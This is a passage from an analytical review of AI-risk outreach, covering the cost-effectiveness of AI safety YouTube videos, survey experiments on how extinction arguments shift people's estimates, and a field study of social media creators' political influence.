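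The TikTok account ranks first by views but fifth by the combined score, which appears to use its uncorrected viewing time. With the correction, it would rank first on both. Other figures in the table are also doubtful. Trazzi said that Abramovitch had credited the podcast with the 17 million views of the Future of Life Institute's whole channel, when the podcast itself had about 1 million. AI in Context and AI Species stay near the top whether ranked by minutes or views, and Rational Animations stays near the bottom.

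Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, thought his low ranking was unfair to new shows, because most of their value lies in the chance that they grow. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict plenty of it. The comparison has a more serious bias in YouTube's favor, because it covered only channels that survived. As one commenter noted, a fair test of YouTube as an investment would include channels that started and collapsed.

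### Emails, learning and influence

Several commenters objected that minutes matter only if something happens afterwards. One compared counting them to counting the bed nets a charity distributes when the aim is to prevent malaria. Chen admitted he was more confident about the rankings than about what a quality-adjusted minute is worth, and said that perhaps they should have asked how much funders would pay for one.

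Trazzi wanted the estimate to count actions viewers took. His best example was a video by the small channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their political representatives about AI risk. It got about 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. ControlAI, the campaign group that provided the emailing tool, also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. People involved told Trazzi that this video led to many fewer emails. Even 1,500 would be only about one for every 930 views.

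The comparison suggests that the request caused the difference, because Siliconversations spent the whole video asking for emails. Its viewers may also have been more committed to begin with. Counting emails also doesn't show their effect, since an official who receives 2,000 written with the same tool may ignore them. Trazzi conceded that the bigger video might lead people to do useful things later that nobody could trace to it.

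A maker of interactive training videos argued that Abramovitch had really measured the cost of views, because YouTube doesn't record what viewers understood. He suggested asking viewers questions during the video, as he does in a workshop about AI. About 10% of participants rate AI as important as the evolution of humans at the start of the workshop, and about 40% do by the end. This pre-post comparison has the usual weaknesses of its design, and he has a product to promote. But he is right about YouTube, and a creator could add such questions fairly cheaply.

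A small documentary suggests that viewer-minutes per dollar can be a poor measure of influence. Its maker reported on Manifund that it had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time for about $13,500 in contractors' fees. That is under 12 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is a poor rate. But the maker thought employees of Google DeepMind had seen it, and that this had put pressure on the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. A couple of weeks after the video came out, Hassabis said he would pause AI development if everyone else did.

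If the video caused that statement, it may have been the most cost-effective video on YouTube. The evidence is that the maker's friends at DeepMind commented on the video and Hassabis spoke soon afterwards, but he might well have said the same thing without it. Few creators know what would have happened without their videos, and this uncertainty is far larger than any dispute about how much of a video people watched.

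### What 80,000 Hours learned from AI in Context

The channel's first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, came out in July 2025. The 34-minute video retells AI 2027, a scenario in which forecasters imagine companies and governments racing to build superhuman AI and losing control of it. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The second video was about how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had begun calling itself MechaHitler earlier that month.

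Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, reported the results up to December in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025).

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
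| Viewer-minutes per dollar, before quality adjustment | 525 | 145 |

The last row is calculated from the others. People spent more than twice as long watching the first video as they spent in all of 2024 on everything 80,000 Hours published. Each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents for the first video and about 40 cents for the second. Abramovitch had estimated a lower cost for the first video, $126,000, mainly because he valued the staff's time at a lower rate.

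The same team made both videos in a similar style and at a similar cost, but the first got more than three times as much viewing per dollar. Messinger had warned in September that one big hit was a poor guide to how the next video would do. She thought the AI 2027 video benefited from its topic, its story and a strong emotional ending. 80,000 Hours also announced it in a newsletter to about 500,000 people, a list built partly through paid advertising, and the cost figure leaves out this help. However, people clicked on the video at a higher rate later on, so YouTube seems to have found an audience that liked it more than the newsletter's readers did.

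The retrospective contains much less information about what viewers did next. One view in 45 led to a new subscription, and viewers left 35,000 comments. Messinger did not report any career changes or applications for advice, and she said the team had no good data on who was watching or whether they changed their behaviour. The 2024 EA Survey took place too early to provide that data. The team wanted viewers to do something but hadn't decided what. When a reader asked what the videos were for, Messinger agreed that this was the team's biggest open question and hoped to answer it within a quarter or two.

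The comments and ratings don't show whether viewers were persuaded either. Just over 97% of ratings were likes, but people who dislike the subject rarely finish a half-hour video about it. Critics said the video was alarmist, too speculative and gave too much credence to the idea that language models could become superintelligent. One critic from inside the movement said it mostly didn't make an argument. That is a fidelity problem, since a viewer could remember the story vividly and still not know why anyone believes it.

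### How much a watched hour is worth

Messinger compared an hour spent watching video with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Readers are more likely to be people the organisation wants to recruit, and they probably concentrate harder, but most video viewers would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She thought an hour watched might reasonably be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour read.

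If an hour of watching is worth a third of an hour of reading, the AI 2027 video was worth about 467,000 hours of reading, or three times what the whole website received in 2024. If it is worth a three-hundredth, the video was worth about 4,700 hours, or eleven days of the website's traffic. This conversion rate matters far more than anything else in the calculation because it is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, while views, watch time and cost are all known to within perhaps 25%.

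Under the same range, 11 cents per hour watched becomes between 33 cents and $33 per equivalent hour of reading. Messinger wrote that even the high figure was towards the cheaper end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, but she didn't list the other programmes' costs. For the MechaHitler video, the high figure would be about $120. The organisation as a whole spent about $18 per hour of engagement in 2024, but that also paid for career advice and a job board, which people use without spending many hours on them. At the high end of the range, then, the videos don't look like clearly good value.

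80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. These generally met or exceeded its expectations at the time, but a 2025 internal analysis found that they weren't attracting especially promising people cheaply enough. The organisation cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million and moved towards making its own content, starting with video. It had not yet chosen any measures of success for the video programme.

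80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the video team doubled to four people, and that by May 2026 the AI 2027 video had passed 10 million views and the MechaHitler video 3 million. The MechaHitler video had won a Webby, an award for internet content. A third video explains the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which answers the complaint that the AI 2027 video told a story without making an argument. The team also built a web page to help viewers decide what to do next, so it should at least be able to count how many people reach that page. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that other groups have started recruiting established creators instead of building their own channels.

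### Watching the viewers

A Berkeley economics student who helped run the university's AI safety group asked for $14,800 on Manifund to calibrate Abramovitch and Chen's measure by observing viewers directly. The student planned eight screenings of AI safety videos, each with ten people paid $40 an hour, to see what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and YouTube comments for accuracy and depth of reflection, and four experts would check the scoring rules. The student hoped to learn which YouTube statistics correlate with real understanding, so that funders could use them for other videos.

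No results from the proposed study seem to have appeared. It would have cost less than a tenth of what 80,000 Hours spent on the AI 2027 video, and it addressed the question that matters most to the estimate, but its design would have answered only part of that question. Eighty paid volunteers in Berkeley are unlikely to resemble the millions who watched at home, and with so few people an estimated percentage could easily be off by ten points. The study also had no comparison group, so it could have shown whether people understood a video but not whether the video changed their beliefs.

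## Experiments that show people arguments about AI extinction

Since 2022, several groups have shown people an article, a video or a short argument about AI extinction and asked for their views. Most did not use a proper comparison group, and some campaign on AI risk and had reason to hope their messages worked.

### The same people, before and after

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study that Alexia Georgiadis carried out for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks. The participants were 500 American and Dutch adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, in ten groups of 50. Three groups each watched a different video (an Elon Musk compilation, a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie or a CNN segment), and the other seven each read a different article, three of which were from Dutch newspapers.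 Before and after, all participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century.

The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did, and women's estimates rose more than men's. But Georgiadis had no comparison group, so the videos and articles may account for only part of the 6.8-point rise. The gap between videos and articles is also hard to interpret. All three videos were in English, so some of the gap may be due to differences between Americans and Dutch people.

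Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Georgiadis counted an item as effective for a person if they moved AI up the list afterwards or added it. Items were effective for between 26% and 64% of people, with an average of 40%. People who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone are likely to list AI even if the video didn't persuade them, so the measure reflects memory as much as belief.

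Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities warned against generalising from Prolific's users, who are more educated and liberal than Americans overall (74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump). Another reader attributed the CNN segment's success to Stephen Hawking's reputation. A third replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker who speaks well.

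The Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a question about how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | People who moved AI up their list or added it | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TIME*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, on the AI researcher Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
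| CNBC, on the AI researcher Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| *TIME*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Not given | about 4 points | 1.3 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets work better, since more than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *TIME* at least somewhat, while 55% to 62% trusted Fox. With 50 people per item, most of the differences in the table could easily be due to chance. A sample that leans Democratic would also probably discount Fox, while Fox's own viewers might not. The Observatory deserves credit for publishing the last row, because Barten is its director and wrote the summary of the first study.

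Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, used a weaker design. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four readings of about three minutes on catastrophic risks, then asked how it had changed their concern. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned and 21% said they were much more concerned. Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives, and he recruited the rest through Prolific for $125.71.

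Wilson took this as confirmation that public opinion is easy to move, but he never asked how concerned people were beforehand, so he had only their own account of the change. He also described an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as a moderate effect on concern. That statistic measures how much the four groups differed, so it can't show that reading something had more effect than reading nothing. A story about gradually losing control to AI did best and an explanation of how AI systems take their goals literally did worst, but the differences between the readings were not statistically significant.

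### An evening at Harvard

The newest study has the same design as the Observatory's but a more unusual audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the before and after surveys of 89 of them.

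Respondents chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints of these bands to describe a rise from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times.

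The audience was also far from typical. When AI Impacts put an almost identical question to machine-learning researchers in 2023, their median answer was 5%. People who attend a talk with that title mostly already think the subject is serious. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the event, agreement rose only to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

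The more interesting result came from comparing people by how much they had already read or heard about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it the same | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
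| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

All four groups started from similar estimates, so the experienced people's estimates could have changed as much as the newcomers'. The most likely explanation is that the experienced people had already taken the arguments into account. That fits the Forecasting Research Institute's project, in which people who had long thought about AI barely changed their estimates after eight weeks of discussion. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey. People whose minds Soares had just changed may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which could explain part of the pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

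People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that respondents had genuinely revised their beliefs. But a good speaker would have the same effect whether or not he was right, and the speaker here was one of the two people analysing the answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that, even in an anonymous survey, listeners may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after an hour of hearing that AI could kill them.

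### Arguments shown with their counterarguments

Nathan Young, who wrote the formula for the risk of a tweet, also worked with AI Impacts on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which includes counterarguments to each argument. One argument is that AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. The counterarguments are that inventing a terrible weapon doesn't make anyone likely to use it, and that weapons deadly enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon.

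Young and AI Impacts wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would also seem weak to the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the resulting four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or become substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

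In the first round, people saw the argument with its counterarguments, and 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates had just called the argument fairly compelling. Young and AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in the main round 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. On average, the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points.

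The gap between 20% and 15% is small. If people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap that wide would appear about one time in fifteen in a sample of 500. The reversal in the first round is based on only 40 people but is much less likely to be due to chance. The reversal matters for social media because almost any post about AI extinction attracts replies that dispute it, and readers see the post and the replies together.

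After seeing the reversal, a reader suggested adding an answer to each counterargument. The Harvard event was similar: Kestin raised objections, Soares answered them, and estimates went up. But that audience had come to hear Soares and might have raised its estimates without the answers. A proper test would randomly assign groups to get the argument alone, the argument with objections, or the argument with objections and answers.

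How participants entered their estimates made as much difference as some of the arguments. They typed a number, moved a slider, or clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their estimates much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. People with buttons gave lower estimates from the start. Young thought this was because the buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem reasonable.

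Answer buttons that offer ranges also make changes in opinion harder to measure. AI Impacts converted each range to roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the product of its two ends), so 1–5% became about 2.2% and 5–25% became about 11.2%. A person whose opinion rose from 4.9% to 5.1% would therefore count as a rise of 9 points. The Harvard survey has the same weakness, since a move from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points.

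Young and AI Impacts added a dummy argument to the ten serious ones. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates, ahead of two serious arguments. One reader of the LessWrong post *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* objected that the music argument is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and that people may have rated it on that basis. The reader also didn't know what "substantially disempowered" meant, and could think of versions that weren't especially bad.

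The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a hostile agent came next. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, performed worst. This seems to contradict the Observatory's view that a respected professor in a trusted outlet worked best. A reader offered a plausible explanation. The argument mentioned that experts put the probability of extinction at, say, 5%, but the median participant had started at 11% and the mean was 24%, so the expert figure gave a typical participant a reason to lower their estimate. A professor on CNN who explains the danger without giving a number doesn't have this problem.

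The same reader doubted that the starting estimates meant much, because the world would look very different if ordinary people really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a related objection to AI Impacts' surveys of researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he had declined to answer many of the questions because they presupposed the existential-risk perspective. If people make up a number when a researcher asks for one, a change of a point or two may be weak evidence of what they believe.

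In Wilson's study, 79% of people said a short reading had made them more worried. When AI Impacts instead asked people for an estimate before and after a short reading, 20% gave a higher one afterward. The readings and the people differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked, since it is easy to tell a researcher that his article had an effect even if it didn't.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

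Critics of AI safety, including many of the AI ethics researchers who argue with its supporters on Twitter, say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday for this reason. The most careful experiments on extinction messages test this claim.

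For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, balanced for sex and ideology. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. In each experiment, the researchers assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its present harms, the third group read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content varied.

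Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording mixed up several things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be. The third, with 4,800 people, used all the questions. The table shows how much the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

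| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
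| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, so three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and the rest not changing. The experiment had a control group, so it is much better evidence of an effect than the Observatory had, though participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

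The only result on present harms that supports the critics is a fall of 0.42 in how much impact people expected. After the correction, it narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found a slight rise. Weighting the two results by sample size gives a fall of about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, which is too small to matter. All the other results in the lower rows are increases, which may mean that worry about one danger from AI tends to increase worry about the others. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

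Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, welcomed the result but complained that Hoes had described existential risk on Twitter as "sci-fi doom". He thought her wording made the finding more credible, since she was evidently not biased in his favour. But the finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because people reading five headlines don't have to choose between worries the way a parliament with one slot for an AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget does.

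Serious critics make the argument in that form. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's work counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, such as the claim that talk of extinction causes hype and investment, and finds some of them weak. It argues that ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry. But it accepts that technology executives who warn of catastrophe while resisting regulation could distract from present harms. Neither paper is an experiment, and testing for distraction in institutions would mean tracing how legislators and funders spent their time, which nobody has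 done as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested individuals.

### Which messages make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would move people to act. Philip Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI. He and his colleagues write as people who acted because of warnings about extinction. They argue that such warnings don't work on most others, because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives.

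An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least motivating equally often.

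Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in almost every demographic group, though it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about children did well whatever their wording, even with people who had no children. One odd line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health.

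Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when Altman and others signed their statement, but remained very rare. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. They concede that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting interest.

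These results are convincing evidence of what people find relevant, but much weaker evidence of what changes their behaviour, because nobody in the test signed anything and people are not good at predicting what would make them write to a politician. The scores are also purely relative. If all 18 messages would have moved half the country to act, and the ones about jobs slightly more, the weakest would still have scored low. The survey was about mobilising the public, so it didn't test recruitment. A theme that most people rank last may still work best for a small group who then devote their careers to it, which is how a good part of the AI safety movement came about.

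The best argument against the paper's strategy came from an EA Forum commenter, before the paper was published. The commenter thought polls already showed that many voters could be persuaded about extinction risk. They saw no benefit in emphasizing milder fears instead, and thought it could do a lot of harm if governments responded with policies that addressed only those fears. Age limits on chatbots, for example, would satisfy many parents but do nothing about superintelligence.

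Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this. They argue that the policies that would prevent chatbots from harming teenagers, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, would also help against catastrophic risks. Environmental policy similarly grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. But they admit that the campaign could stall at age limits, and that the outcome depends on campaigners deliberately linking the small harms to the large ones. The test provides no evidence on whether campaigners can do this, which would at some point require mentioning extinction to people who were drawn in by other concerns.

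Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the works that successfully raised public concern, which counts against the claim that extinction can't mobilise people. They argue that the danger was familiar to viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages might do better once people can point to a disaster that AI has already caused.

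Making the danger vivid may help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about one risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories increased concern, but those about a single victim increased it significantly more. The most compelling was an imagined future story about one victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. So AI risk may seem abstract, as Trippenbach and colleagues complain, partly because of how campaigners write about it.

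A reader of the study objected that raising concern is a good goal only if people also come to understand something true. This is the fidelity argument again, and it applies to all of these experiments because none checked whether people who became more worried could explain why.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement. The most common was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction and 8.8% thought that people would stay in control. Arguing that AI could be lethal addresses the last two objections but not the first, because someone can accept the danger and still worry more about paying rent.

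### How long it lasts, and what happens on a feed

Almost all of these researchers asked their final questions within minutes of showing the message. The Observatory said that about half of the effects it measured would tend to last, but it had not followed up with its participants. The figure comes from research on newspaper opinion pieces, which *Existential Risk Observatory results and 2022 targets* cites as showing that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading one and that about half of those changes persist. It is unclear whether the same holds for a number that someone makes up on the spot about human extinction.

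At the rate Wilson paid, it would cost roughly $800 to find out by giving 500 people a second short survey a month later, though some would not reply. Kestin and Soares could not have done this because their respondents were anonymous.

No new randomised test of a short extinction message seems to have come out in 2026, and the largest set of experiments is from the first half of 2024. Public awareness of AI as an extinction risk appears to have grown since then. When the Observatory asked Americans to name three possible causes of extinction, 7% mentioned AI without prompting in December 2022 and 12% did in April 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share has since doubled, though the method is rough and each sample contains about 300 people. If the Harvard pattern is real, a message has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before, and there are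 fewer of them every year.

Survey participants are also asked to read the message, while most people who see a link on social media don't click on it. At the click rate in Branch and colleagues' trial, about one for every 160 views, a million views of a tweet linking to an article would send about 6,250 people to it. If all of them read to the end and raised their estimates of the chance of extinction by the Observatory's 6.8 points, the average rise among everyone who saw the tweet would be about 0.04 points, and half of that might fade. A post that makes its whole argument in the text, or a video that plays automatically, would lose fewer people.

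Social media also differs from these experiments because people can reply to posts. AI Impacts' first round suggests that even a few polite objections can turn a small rise in concern about AI extinction into a fall.

In other ways, a survey may understate the effect of a social media feed. People rarely encounter an idea through a single article by a stranger that a researcher shows them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election studies going back to the 1940s, which found that voters were influenced mainly by people they knew and respected in their own communities. Viewers on YouTube and TikTok may come to feel that they know and respect someone they watch every day, and a ten-minute experiment can't reproduce that.

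## A five-month experiment on following social media creators

The experiments on warnings about AI extinction mostly lasted a few minutes, and participants had no prior connection to whoever was warning them. To study the effects of watching the same creators for months, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment during the 2024 American election campaign, reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged most of them to follow five creators who were new to them. They surveyed everyone at the start, shortly before the election and in January 2025.

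### The creators and the payments

The researchers picked 60 creators, 20 of each kind:

- Political creators covered news and politics from a progressive point of view, and many openly favoured the Democrats. An AI model that classified the videos judged 77% of them political.
- Mostly apolitical creators made videos about subjects such as food, fashion and art. The Better Internet Initiative, which helps creators explain policy issues, also paid them to make about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos each on climate, democracy, the economy or health. About 20% of their videos were political.
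- Non-political creators made comedy, travel videos and the like. About 10% of their videos counted as political.

Software matched each participant with five creators of one kind, based on the participant's interests. People who followed non-political creators served as a placebo group, since they also had a reason to spend more time on social media. A control group received no encouragement. Every two weeks, another group received an email and text message newsletter that summarised the initiative's points, with no creator involved.

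The researchers also varied the payment at random. Some participants received only the recommendations, and some could earn a dollar for each creator they proved they followed. The rest could take nine quizzes, one every two weeks, and earn $20 each time they answered at least four of five questions about their creators correctly. The questions covered non-political details, so participants learned no politics from the quizzes themselves. Each combination of creators and payment had about 360 people, and the control group had about twice as many.

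Two of the paper's authors came from the Better Internet Initiative, which had a stake in the result. The academic authors kept sole control of the data and registered their predictions in advance.

### What people watched

Participants who took the quizzes reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each of their creators, while the control group reported 2.5 from the creators they might have been assigned. Because people remember their viewing badly, Chmel and colleagues also paid participants to share their YouTube histories, and 1,149 did. On YouTube alone, the quiz-takers had watched six to eight videos per creator, while the average person in the control group had watched one video from all five creators combined. Only 119 people supplied usable TikTok histories, which showed roughly twice as much viewing as YouTube.

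Participants did much of this viewing to prepare for the quizzes, watching 9.5 times as much of their creators' content in weeks when a quiz was open. Without quizzes, the recommendations and one-dollar payments increased viewing by only about 30% as much as with them. Chmel and colleagues therefore base their main results on the quiz-takers. Even among quiz-takers assigned to political or mostly apolitical creators, only about 6% of the YouTube videos they watched came from those creators.

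### From being encouraged to actually watching

Some people ignored their creators despite the money. The encouragement got between 50% and 80% of people to watch who otherwise wouldn't have, depending on whether "watching" means at least one video or at least 50. Chmel and colleagues compare whole groups, including the people who ignored the creators, so they measure the effect of being encouraged, which should be smaller than the effect of watching.

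An invented example shows how to get from one to the other. Researchers encourage 1,000 people to follow a creator who supports a new law, and leave another 1,000 alone. 650 people in the encouraged group watch the creator, as do 50 in the other group who find the creator on their own. Afterwards 460 people in the encouraged group support the law, compared with 400 in the other group, so encouragement raises support by 6 percentage points.

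The encouragement made 600 additional people watch. If it affected opinions only by making people watch, those 600 must account for all 60 additional supporters, so watching raised support among them by 10 percentage points (60 ÷ 600). In general, this effect equals the effect of encouragement divided by the difference in the share who watched, here 6 ÷ 0.60.

Comparing the watchers in the encouraged group with the people who ignored the creator would overstate the effect. Suppose 338 of the 650 watchers support the law (52%) and 122 of the 350 others do (35%). The gap is 17 points, but 7 of those come from differences between people who agree to watch and people who don't. Dividing the 6-point difference to get 10 points doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the margin of error grows in the same proportion. If the 6 points had a margin of error of 4 points, the 10 points would have a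 margin of nearly 7.

Chmel and colleagues chose not to make this conversion for their political results because the quizzes also increased people's total time on social media by about 10%. The quizzes could therefore have changed opinions through videos by other people, which breaks the assumption that encouragement works only through the assigned creators.

### What changed

The table compares the quiz-takers in each group with the control group. The margins of error are at the 95% level, calculated from the paper's standard errors. Several results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the control group past about 4% of that group.

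| Outcome | Political creators | Mostly apolitical creators | Non-political creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about political news, October (control 43%) | +19 points (±5) | +10 points (±5) | +5 points (±5) |
| The same, January (control 57%) | +14 points (±5) | +8 points (±5) | +6 points (±5) |
| Liberal policy views, October | +0.02 (±0.10) | +0.04 (±0.10) | −0.07 (±0.10) |
| The same, January | +0.04 (±0.10) | +0.02 (±0.11) | +0.07 (±0.11) |
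| Favourable view of Democrats, October | +0.05 (±0.06) | −0.01 (±0.07) | −0.07 (±0.06) |
| Trust in institutions, January | +0.09 (±0.09) | +0.04 (±0.10) | +0.13 (±0.09) |
| Gave to at least one liberal cause, January (control 61%) | +9 points (±5) | +12 points (±6) | +6 points (±6) |

The clearest effect was on knowledge. The questions were about news that the initiative's videos had not covered, such as which state Tim Walz governed, so participants learned more than the sponsored points. Followers of mostly apolitical creators learned about half as much as followers of political creators, apparently without noticing, since they reported following politics no more closely than the control group.

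The effect on policy views is much less certain. Chmel and colleagues emphasise that just before the election, followers of political and mostly apolitical creators were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the placebo group. But they were hardly more liberal than the control group, and most of the gap arose because the placebo group had moved slightly to the right. Chmel and colleagues suggest that social media was more conservative than their young, liberal-leaning participants, so spending more time there moved people to the right unless progressive creators counteracted the effect.

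That is plausible, but the data barely support it. For the mostly apolitical creators, the gap with the placebo group was 0.11, with a margin of error of 0.12. Chmel and colleagues count it as statistically significant because they registered a one-sided test, which only detects a change in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. By January the gap had disappeared, and the placebo group was if anything a little more liberal than the control group.

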